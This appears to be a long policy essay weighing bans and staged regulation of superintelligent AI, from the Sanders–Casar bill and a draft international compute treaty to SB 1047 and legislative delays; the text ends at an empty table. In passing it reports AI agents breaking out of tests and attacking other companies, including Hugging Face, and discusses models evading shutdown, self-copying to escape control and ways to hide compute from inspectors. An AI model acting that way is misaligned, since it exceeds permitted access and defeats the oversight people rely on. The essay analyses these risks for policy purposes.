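In 1995, governments agreed to prohibit blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. They could define those weapons by their purpose, because someone has to design a laser specifically to blind people. Superintelligence has no such distinguishing feature. A training run might produce a slightly better chatbot or something far more capable, and the developer might not know which until afterwards.

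A ban therefore has to target something that comes before superintelligence. It could forbid abilities that a model would probably show on the way there, such as automating AI research, though these appear only after training. It could limit training compute, which can be applied before training but becomes less effective as methods improve. Banning research into better methods would prevent that, but research is much harder to monitor than a data centre.

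In March, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would restrict only computing power. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes a safety law. The ban would be easy to enforce because large building sites are hard to hide, but it is badly targeted. Companies could still train new models in their existing data centres, but they couldn't build a new one even if it only served customers.

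### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders proposed a more direct approach, a ban on superintelligent AI, on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He and Representative Greg Casar published the text of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) on 23 September.

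Sen. Sanders's bill would permanently ban any AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains. It would also ban any AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. The sponsors narrowed the definition before publishing the text. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), their earlier summary covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which today's best models arguably do.

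The narrower definition still leaves unclear whether a model must outperform the average adult or the best living expert. Suppose a court divided human thinking into 100 domains, and a model beat the average adult in 70 of them but the best expert in only five. It would be a superintelligence only by the first comparison. A developer facing a prison sentence would need to know which comparison applied.

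The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, as quoted by Del Schlangen in Reason. The bill lists six, and any one of them makes a system illegal. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Others include evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and helping to design nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026). Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company.

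The bill would also temporarily pause development of advanced systems, starting at 10^25 FLOP according to HK01. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set up rules and a model review process. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The EU uses the same figure only to require tests and paperwork, so a pause is much harsher.

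The length of the pause would depend heavily on the president, who would appoint the department's head. A president who wanted to end it quickly could choose someone who would approve almost anything. One who neglected to fill the post might prolong it for years. Congress could reduce both problems by naming an existing agency to run the reviews at first and by requiring a new vote to continue the pause after, say, 18 months.

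A company that broke the rules could lose its charter and have to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and HK01 adds that the government could seize its assets. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalty for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Employees who did not make the decisions could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Such penalties make some sense for a project that might kill everyone, because a fine would do little to deter a company that expects to dominate the world economy, but they make much less sense for a model that is only slightly better than last year's.

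### Would the bill outlaw today's models?

Schlangen mainly objects that today's models already have the listed traits. He cites the sponsors' own press release, which says that AI models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that is true, OpenAI and Anthropic would break the law by keeping their current models. He adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

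The sponsors do not seem to have answered him directly, but their press release suggests what they would say. In the version republished in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar says the bill would "immediately halt" other dangerous capabilities, including AI that replaces humans in developing new AI. The new department would supervise their removal. So the sponsors apparently want the bill to cover existing models and expect companies to make them safer rather than delete them.

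This answer is only partly convincing. Developers can train a model to refuse hacking requests, but the ability usually stays in the model, and someone with a copy may be able to bring it back, so it is unclear whether a model that refuses still has the banned trait. The timing is also a problem, because if Congress passed the bill in March 2027, Alder's new model could be illegal at once, and the department meant to supervise the repairs would not exist yet.

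The wording could also fail in court. American judges can strike down a criminal law if an ordinary person cannot tell what it forbids. Almost any improvement in AI "could lead to" superintelligence in some sense, and people could disagree about whether doubling the speed of research counts as "greatly" accelerating it. The bill does not define recursive self-improvement, although Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar called it a critical target.

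The bill would be much stronger if it separated the permanent ban from the precursors. A model that showed a listed trait in a specified test could trigger a review and a temporary halt, with prison only for people who defied the halt or hid the result. Casar may be moving towards a simpler bill himself. He said in November that a "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract some Republicans. That bill would need to define recursive self-improvement, which the current bill does not do.

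Another weakness is that the ban is permanent. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes an appeal, backed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, for a prohibition that could end once there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Congress could repeal a permanent ban too, but a stated condition gives researchers a goal and makes the law easier to defend to people who want the technology's benefits.

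### Support in Congress and the UK bill

WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026) reports that Casar cites a poll by the progressive think tank Data for Progress in which about 70% of Americans supported an immediate ban and about 25% opposed it. Polls on unfamiliar subjects depend heavily on wording, so this result probably reflects unease about AI more than support for this bill. Some people at AI companies also support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games."

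The Los Angeles Times described the bill as unlikely to pass in September, when Republicans controlled Congress. The Democrats' victory in November improves its chances of a hearing. Representative Yassamin Ansari, who backs the bill, wants a pause on advanced AI to be the party's first priority in January, HK01 reports. But President Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence," and Democrats are well short of the votes to override a veto.

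A lighter U.S. Senate bill, *S. 2938* (2025), from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, might be easier to pass. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced models and assess whether they could reach superintelligence or escape human control. The department would also propose ways to prevent or manage these outcomes, possibly including nationalisation, and send Congress a plan for permanent rules within 360 days. This would give lawmakers better evidence before they decided on a ban. But at the recent rate of progress, models would be able to complete tasks about ten times as long by the time the plan was due.

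The UK also has a bill to ban superintelligence, Perrigo (2026) reported in Time in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The bill has little chance without the government's support, because ministers control most of the time in the House of Commons. If it passed, it would mainly affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. But DeepMind trains its models on Google's computers, many of which are abroad, so a ban that covered only work done in Britain might just lead some researchers to move to California.

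### A draft international agreement

Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a much more detailed plan in November 2025. Their draft agreement would start with a coalition led by the US and China, which have most of the world's leading AI developers. Other countries could join, and members would stop exporting AI chips to those that stayed out. A new international body would set the technical rules and employ the inspectors.

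The agreement first limits the size of training runs.

| Computation used in training | What the developer may do |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Train without asking anyone |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Declare the run beforehand, hand over the training code and accept monitoring; the international body can refuse |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Nothing: such runs are illegal |

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would prevent anyone from improving an existing model indefinitely. These limits are very low. In 2024, DeepSeek's V3 used about three times the training maximum, and Alder's model used 300 times as much. The agreement would therefore stop all frontier training, including a lot that has nothing to do with superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept this because nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would need.

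Next, countries would move any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored data centres. Each H100 performs about a thousand trillion operations a second, so 16 of them running at 40% of full speed would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A university laboratory could keep a cluster of that size without inspectors, and the rule would not affect ordinary laptops and phones.

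Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is one of the more practical parts of the plan, because very few companies can make advanced chips. Most come from TSMC in Taiwan, and the machines that print the finest circuits come from a single Dutch company, ASML. A country that wanted a secret supply would have to reproduce an industry that took decades to develop.

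The agreement would also restrict research, which is probably its most controversial part. It would ban work on more efficient training methods and on ways to train a model across many scattered computers, since either could make the compute limits useless. Each country would have to pass its own laws against such research. Inspectors could interview researchers, and governments would protect whistleblowers.

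Finally, a country that suspected another of cheating could ask for an inspection of a site. Members could share intelligence with the international body and respond to violations with sanctions. In an extreme case, they could sabotage or attack a data centre. An agreement this important would need some way to deal with a country that refused to stop, but sabotage or an attack could lead to a war if the intelligence was wrong.

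Under the agreement, people could keep using existing models, and companies could still build products on them. The international body could make exceptions for safe fields such as medical software and driverless cars. The main loss would be the next generation of general-purpose models.

### Where cheating would be easiest

Moving chips into monitored buildings is not enough. A data centre with 100,000 chips running at 40% of full speed could reach the training limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, so inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing.

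Inspectors could check for secret training in several ways. Chips that train a large model together exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips that answer customers' questions can work in small groups, so inspectors could limit the connections between groups. They could also rerun random samples of the work to see whether the results match what the operator declared. Suppose 1% of the chips were secretly training a model. If inspectors sampled 300 chips at random, the chance of missing all the cheating would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. This calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise training when they see it and that the operator cannot switch tasks before they look. Nobody has yet tried these methods on this scale between rival countries.

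Hidden chips are a bigger problem. A secret site with 1,000 AI chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. It would use only a megawatt or two, about as much as a large hospital, so it would probably not stand out in spy satellite images. Millions of AI chips are already in use, and if the records missed one in a thousand, a cheat might find enough for such a site.

But the low limit leaves a wide margin for error. The same 1,000 hidden chips would need about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A country could break the agreement slightly without getting near superintelligence, and a violation large enough to matter would be much easier to find.

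That margin would not last if training methods kept improving. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP could match today's 10^26 FLOP run in about four years. The compute limits therefore depend on the ban on research, where verification is weakest. A few people can develop a better training method in private, test it on a small cluster, and store it in a short file. The ban would also be hard to enforce without interfering with ordinary computer science, and in the US it might violate constitutional free speech protections.

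A more realistic agreement would probably leave most research unrestricted and instead lower the compute limits every year or two. This would be less secure, and the limits would eventually affect computers that many people own. But it could give governments several years to learn more, without having inspectors decide what scientists may study.

### Deterrence and competition instead of a ban

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that countries will restrain each other without a treaty. If one country got close to building AI that could dominate the world, a rival power would sabotage the project, starting with spying and cyberattacks and moving on to bombing data centres if necessary. Since every country knows this, they argue, none has much reason to try to build such AI. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear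 doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Deterrence has the advantage of requiring neither trust nor a signed agreement. But nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is easy to recognise, while progress in AI happens quietly inside companies. A government could miss the crucial step and attack too late, or start a war over a harmless project. Inspections would make both mistakes less likely. Scher and colleagues' agreement also relies on the threat of force in the end, so it could be seen as a form of deterrence with much better information.

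LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* summarises Amodei's proposals for combining competition with a deal. The US would slow China down by restricting chip exports, improving security at American laboratories and preventing Chinese companies from copying American models. It would also offer China an agreement that banned certain dangerous uses, required tests before release and limited the speed of recursive self-improvement. The two countries could pause AI development together if the risks became too high.

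LawAI sees a tension between these two aims. If China expects the US to hold it back whatever happens, it has little to gain from a deal. The restrictions give the US bargaining power only if it is willing to lift them in return for something. But lifting them is risky too, because China would keep the chips if the deal collapsed. One way to reduce that risk would be to sell China chips only for data centres that international inspectors could visit, so the inspectors would know where the chips were.

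### What a ban would give up

The technology think tank ITIF (2026) called the Sanders bill a "profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. These benefits are real, and a long delay might lead to many deaths. Wider use of existing models could still provide much of the value, since most hospitals and businesses have barely begun to use them. But treatments that only a better model could discover would come later or not at all.

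The disagreement over a ban depends on whether it would reduce the risk from superintelligence, and a rough calculation shows by how much it would have to. Suppose better AI would save a million lives a year, so a five-year ban would mean five million deaths that AI could have prevented. If superintelligence might kill all eight billion people alive, the ban would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of that by more than 5 million / 8 billion, or about 0.06 percentage points. Many AI researchers think the risk is far higher than this, so a ban would only have to remove a small part of it. But if the ban only passed the lead to a less careful developer, those five million people would die without any reduction in the risk.

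That is the strongest argument against a ban in one country. Casar replies that Chinese models learn from American ones, so American rules combined with export controls would slow China as well. He is probably right for a while, perhaps the year or so that the AI Futures Project estimates. After that, China could continue alone, and the US would have less influence over what it built. A ban by the US alone could therefore allow more time for negotiations, which would still be necessary.

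Casar also thinks acting first would help the negotiations. In Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026), he says domestic safeguards are the best way to show that the US is serious. But acting first could also weaken the US position, since a country that has already stopped has less to offer. Congress could show some commitment and still have something to offer by pausing the largest training runs for a fixed period and extending the pause only if China accepted similar limits.

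### Talks between the US and China

Sanders had hoped that Trump and President Xi Jinping would negotiate an AI treaty when they met in September 2026. They agreed on much less. On 25 September the US announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Reuters. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", which is clearer because Trump uses "super intelligence" loosely. It is unclear what the talks have produced since then.

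The Cold War offers some reason to hope that rivals can agree on limits. The US and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, and in August they agreed to ban nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on how to inspect for them, and they did not limit the number of long-range missiles until 1972. Sanders prefers to cite the later agreement between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, which eliminated a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases. But that agreement came 24 years after the hotline, and countries may not have that long to agree on rules for AI.

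The US and China could follow the 1963 nuclear test ban and start with what they can already check. They could exchange lists of their largest data centres, which satellites can see anyway, and each open one to the other's inspectors for a trial. Neither country would have to slow its AI development or reveal how its models work. The trial would show whether inspectors can tell training from ordinary use, which they must be able to do for any limit on training to be worth much.

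## Is it worse to regulate too early or too late?

Regulating too late is worse when nobody can undo the damage, for example once thousands of people have downloaded a model that helps to make biological weapons. For most other risks, a premature rule could easily do more harm than a delay of a year or two. Governments can partly avoid this choice by preparing now, at fairly low cost, and waiting for better evidence before imposing the strictest rules. But preparation only helps if a warning comes before the damage and officials have the legal power to act on it.

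### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change its course fairly easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. A city in 1905 could have limited cars at little cost, but hardly anyone foresaw suburbs that people could reach only by car. A city that wants fewer cars today has to rebuild its transport and perhaps some of its housing.

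*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) discusses Collingridge's dilemma alongside the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to change as fast as technology does. Faster procedures help with the pacing problem, but a legislature that could pass a law overnight would still face Collingridge's dilemma, because it might not know what the law should say. Better information helps with that, though a legislature that had it could still be too slow.

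Governments have made both mistakes. Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) gives American stem-cell research as an example of regulating too early, because the US fell behind after a moratorium in 2001. Its example of regulating too late is social media, where governments did little for two decades. The stem-cell restrictions applied to federal funding and held researchers back for eight years, but President Obama was able to lift most of them himself in 2009. No one can undo the delay on social media that way, because billions of people now use it.

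Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. This applies to rules as well as technologies, so a good early rule is one that a government can easily drop if it turns out to be wrong.

### Why early rules go wrong

In 1992, record companies feared that new digital recorders would let people make perfect copies of albums. Congress responded with the Audio Home Recording Act, which required manufacturers to build in a system that blocked copies of copies and to pay a royalty on recorders and blank media. But the act did not cover ordinary computers, and within a few years people were copying music on those instead. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the act did not cover an early portable MP3 player either.

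*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, uses the 1992 law to show how badly governments predict technology. Winter and Bullock think the US's hands-off approach to the early internet has turned out much better. The law was mostly useless rather than harmful, though, and nuclear power is a better example of a damaging mistake. They argue that overregulation kept nuclear power from competing on cost, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution as a result. An early AI rule that delayed new medicines could do similar damage, and few people would notice because nobody could identify the patients it harmed.

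Poor foresight is also a problem for those who want to wait. Winter and Bullock note that the International Energy Agency spent more than a decade predicting that growth in solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year. Officials who wait until forecasters agree that a danger is close could wait too long.

Early rules also tend to last. Carvão and colleagues summarise the economist George Stigler's explanation that a few companies with a lot at stake lobby harder than a large public whose members each have little at stake. A large AI developer that has already paid to comply with a rule may come to support it, because new competitors have to pay too. The rule could then stay in force long after its original purpose has gone.

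Some libertarians would go further than delaying regulation. Adam Thierer, for example, wants governments to enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards, but otherwise leave AI alone. Winter and Bullock reply that this position usually depends on doubting that AI will become very powerful, since hardly anyone would leave the private ownership of nuclear weapons to the market.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it. New models may arrive quickly, but hospitals and banks adopt them slowly, so people should have time to notice most harms and respond as they develop. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that limit the damage from many kinds of failure, such as better computer security. They oppose restricting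 who can build powerful models, partly because such restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies.

This view works well for harms that depend on wide use, such as biased decisions or lost jobs. It works less well for harm that starts inside the company developing the model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted the model. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that this was a security failure, that ordinary precautions might have prevented it, and that the damage was limited. The disagreement is about whether the damage from the next such failure will also be limited.

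### Steps that nobody could undo

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt frontier AI development, makes a careful case for acting early. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He assumes they would restrain it by limiting training compute, as in his institute's draft agreement. He rates four of these losses as reversible, six as difficult to reverse, and five as almost impossible to reverse. The table lists those in the last group.

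| Development | Why it would be so hard to reverse |
|---|---|
| More efficient training methods | Researchers cannot unlearn them, and dangerous models need fewer and fewer chips |
| A new kind of AI, or models that gain ability by running for longer | Limits on training may no longer limit what a model can do |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | The developer cannot prove that it has deleted every copy |
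| The model's files become public, or thieves take them | The model could probably run on a few chips that nobody monitors |
| Someone releases a model that can survive without human help | It could copy itself to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut it down |

Barnett's argument depends mainly on the difference between training a model and running it. A frontier model might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a handful to run. Inspectors can watch a few huge data centres, whereas a government that acts after training might have to watch every small cluster in the world. Deleting the model would not solve this, because developers routinely save many versions during training and spread copies across different chips. Even the largest openly published models, at about one terabyte, fit on a portable drive.

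Better training methods cause the same problem more slowly. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model needs 100,000 chips to train today, a model of equal ability would need about 11,000 in two years at the lower rate and about 28 at the higher one. A limit on large clusters would still work in the first case but be almost useless in the second.

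Nobody knows where the points of no return are. Developers cannot tell exactly what a model will be able to do before they train it, and governments do not know how many untracked chips would be too many. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before the signs are clear. He recommends tracking AI chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, developing ways to monitor what chips do, making companies report their models' abilities, and talking to China. He would also limit direct sales of AI chips to small customers and have them rent computing power instead, which would inconvenience buyers, but none of these measures would stop anyone from training a model.

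That restraint makes the plan affordable, but nothing on Barnett's list of recommendations would slow the search for more efficient training methods, and he considers such advances almost impossible to reverse. If those methods really improve sixtyfold a year, low-cost preparation might keep the option of restraining AI later open for only a year or two. His ratings are also judgements rather than measurements. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could help to build a harmful one, even if someone would have to modify it first. A strict reader could argue that today's best models already meet that standard.

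Some people argue that even a tiny chance of human extinction justifies strict rules now, because no finite benefit could make up for it. Winter and Bullock answer that powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so strict rules could lead to equally enormous losses. A few AI risks are irreversible, but others can be corrected. For example, a state can fix an unfair hiring program or take a fleet of unsafe cars off the road. Barnett also says that his measures matter less to governments that rely on liability or company reports.

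### Preparing now and regulating later

Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", in which governments avoid heavy rules for now but spend very freely on preparing to regulate. They assume there is a real possibility that, within ten years, AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They also assume that a government needs years to hire experts, set up secure testing and design lawful powers, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start too late.

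Most of Winter and Bullock's proposals concern information. Developers would report test results and security measures to a federal agency, outside auditors would check their claims, and employees could report serious dangers without losing their jobs. The government would also pay more to attract experts, help companies protect their models from theft, and let an agency update the legal definition of a frontier model. The burden on companies would be small. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

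They would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money on a given measure, because a small improvement in such an important transition would be worth far more. That reasoning could justify almost any spending, so it doesn't help a government choose between a testing centre and a whistleblower office, though it does show why cost alone is a weak objection to either.

The benefit of waiting while prepared is an example of option value, which is what it is worth to keep a choice open until more is known. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that a strict rule costs 10 and, if the government adopts it now, always works. There is a 10% chance that AI turns out to be dangerous, in which case it does harm of 200 unless a rule prevents it. A government that waits pays for the rule only if danger appears, but the late rule works only with probability q. The expected cost of waiting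 is:

0.1 × (200 × (1 − q) + 10)

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now | 10 |
| Wait without preparing (q = 0.3) | 15 |
| Wait after preparing (q = 0.7) | 7, plus the cost of preparing |

An unprepared government should adopt the rule now, because waiting costs 15. If preparation raises q to 0.7, waiting is better as long as the preparation costs less than 3. Without spending on preparation, waiting is better only if q is already above 0.55.

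The result is sensitive to the assumed numbers. If the harm were 2,000 instead of 200, the expected loss from waiting after preparing would be 61, and a late rule would have to work more than 95% of the time to justify the delay. But if the early rule worked only 70% of the time, the expected loss from adopting it now would be 10 + 0.1 × 200 × 0.3 = 16, slightly more than from waiting without preparing. People who fear an enormous disaster and people who distrust early rules can therefore both be reasoning correctly from their own assumptions.

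The example treats the chance of danger as known, although experts disagree about it widely. It allows only one strict rule, although a government could start with a mild one and learn from it. It also leaves out the possibility that q falls while the government waits, as Barnett expects, and the possibility that officials misuse the powers they prepare.

Because of that last problem, Winter and Bullock do not propose wider emergency powers. But a government with excellent information and no proper power to act would have a low q, or would improvise, as the US did with export controls in June 2026, two months after their essay appeared. The preparation should include a short-term emergency power, reviewed by a judge, even though this is the part most open to abuse.

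### What economists' models find

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) studies a technology that raises productivity but might do serious damage. It assumes that society learns about the danger over time and that some industries could not give the technology up after adopting it. Under these assumptions, adoption should start slowly and speed up as confidence in the technology's safety grows. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason for slower adoption.

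Joshua Gans comes close to the opposite conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), mainly because he makes a different assumption about how people learn of AI's harms. If people discover harms only by using AI, slow adoption delays the discovery. Faster adoption can then be better, especially if people can reverse it.

Each assumption suits some risks. Lawyers found out largely by using chatbots that they invent court cases, and courts could deal with the results. But nobody should find out through use whether a model helps terrorists make a virus. That kind of danger has to be studied in controlled tests before release, and Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions fit it better.

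Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and delay. The answer depends on how much protection safety research produces, which nobody has measured. In Gan's main scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times too risky without new safety work, so research has to halve the risk about 5.8 times. If a company puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes about 17. The regulator has at most 30 months, 18 for development at full speed plus 12 before a rival catches up. The regulator can't keep both promises if safety research is less than about 57% as productive as the scenario assumes (17.2 / 30 ≈ 0.57).

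Gan finds that a company could keep both promises by doing safety research before development, if safety research is somewhat more productive than that minimum. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so a company that starts a year late can repeat its original development path with an eighth of its chips instead of half. In one version of this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, but they get none of it for the first two years.

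These percentages come from the AI Futures Project's guesses, and the model treats the rival's progress as fixed, so they are not forecasts. The finding about timing is more useful. Safety research may become more productive later, once there are stronger models to study, but a late pause cannot undo a risk that a company has already taken. Gan also cites a result by Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) that a speed limit that adapts to new information gives the best worst-case protection. This gives some theoretical support for rules that tighten, though they still need to start early.

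### California's SB 1047

California faced this choice in February 2024, when State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would at first have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, write a safety plan and be able to shut it down completely, according to Inside Global Tech. The bill would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage, and required yearly outside audits from 2026.

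Alder would have needed its safety plan and shutdown system on the day training began, but SB 53 does not require its report on the model until release, six months later.

The bill divided the industry. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* (2024) quotes the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who warned that it would "cripple" academic research, which relies on openly published models. Andrew Ng, an AI entrepreneur, said the law should regulate applications instead of the technology. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Hugging Face also criticised the bill. But more than 100 employees of AI companies urged the governor to sign it. PYMNTS's *Newsom Vetoes Controversial CA AI Bill* quotes their warning that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", including cyberattacks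 on critical infrastructure.

A committee of the California State Assembly called the requirements "not onerous" and said that developers would need to shut down only models they controlled. Models that people had downloaded would contain no kill switch. This addressed one fear about open research, but a company worried about lawsuits might still have stopped publishing its models.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used for risky purposes, and said rules should rest on evidence about how AI was developing. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

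His point about small models soon looked right. Winter and Bullock note that the final training run for the base model of DeepSeek's R1 apparently cost less than $6 million. The bill's threshold was $100 million, and they add that only a new law could have changed it. But that gap in coverage was a reason to broaden the bill's definition, not to drop its safeguards, and SB 53 has the same gap.

The safeguards were back under consideration within two years. Jackson reports that the expert panel Newsom consulted after the veto did not mention a kill switch in its June 2025 report. In February 2026, Wiener predicted that outside audits might return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). But on 18 September, Newsom himself ordered state agencies to recommend outside checks, a kill switch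 and wider incident reporting, after AI agents had broken out of tests and attacked other companies. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as a change of position in response to public alarm.

The state shutdown power proposed in November goes further than SB 1047, which only required developers to be able to shut down their own models. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order once the danger had passed. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the power is meant for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system. The November report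 also proposes cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents to 48 hours.

Opponents of SB 1047 can fairly claim that its definition aged badly, that no AI catastrophe followed the veto, and that SB 53 became a model for New York and Illinois, which a harsher and more divisive law might not have become. But the delay also had drawbacks. A shutdown requirement passed in 2027 would come at least two years after SB 1047's would have taken effect. SB 1047 also required developers to report a critical failure of their controls if it made a catastrophe more likely. That rule might well have covered the break-ins of 2026, which SB 53 probably does not cover.

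The bill's supporters can fairly claim that they identified useful safeguards before the incidents that made those safeguards popular. But they cannot show that the bill would have prevented the incidents, because a shutdown system does nothing until someone notices that a model is misbehaving. They also cannot use the incidents to prove that every part of the bill was wise, including its limits on release.

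In 2024, California could have adopted only part of the package. It could have required the largest developers to have shutdown systems and report incidents straight away, since both requirements were cheap and easy to repeal, and waited to set the release standard until it knew more.

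## Can a law be written to tighten in time?

A law can tighten in time only if the legislature writes the stricter steps into it in advance. A new statute usually takes a year or two to impose its first duty, and at the recent pace, the length of the tasks AI can complete could grow eightfold in one year. Officials who only have to confirm that the trigger for a stricter step has occurred could act within weeks. But they would need expert staff and testers whom the companies do not choose, and California has only just started to set up such a system.

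### How long laws take

| Law | Proposed | Adopted | In force | First enforceable duty | Months from proposal to duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2024 | February 2025 for banned uses, August 2026 for general-purpose models | 45 and 63 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 | 22 |
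| Illinois's SB 315 | By May 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, or January 2028 for audits | At least 7 and 19 |

California looks fast partly because the table leaves out SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed. Counting from that bill's introduction in February 2024, the state took 23 months. The 63-month figure is a little unfair to the EU, since lawmakers agreed on the compute threshold only in December 2023, 32 months before the Commission could enforce the rules that depend on it. The Illinois figures are minimums because they start from the month the legislature passed the bill.

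Lawmakers choose some of the delay. California gave companies three months between the governor's signature and the first duty, while New York gave them a year to prepare for much the same duties.

To convert a delay into growth in capability, divide it by the time that models take to double the length of task they can complete:

growth = 2^(months of delay / doubling time in months)

METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025 was a doubling about every seven months, and more recent estimates are close to four.

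| Delay | Growth at a seven-month doubling | Growth at a four-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months (SB 53) | 3-fold | 8-fold |
| 18 months | 6-fold | 23-fold |
| 22 months (RAISE Act) | 9-fold | 45-fold |
| 32 months (EU compute threshold) | 24-fold | 256-fold |

These figures mainly describe software tasks with clear success criteria, and a model that can handle tasks 23 times as long is not 23 times as dangerous. The risk might hardly change for a year and then jump when models gain one particular ability, or it might fall because defences improved faster. The figures are more useful as a warning that lawmakers' evidence may be out of date, because the models may be very different from the ones they studied.

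By the same formula, growth stays below a factor of G only if the delay is shorter than the doubling time multiplied by log₂ G. A legislature willing to accept fourfold growth would have 14 months at the slower pace and eight at the faster one. Illinois may have come close to eight months, but it could copy most of its text from California. A legislature that starts from nothing will rarely be that quick, so the law has to be able to change without new legislation.

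### Seven ways to shorten the delay

| Design | Example | Can it loosen as well as tighten? | Who could capture it? | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
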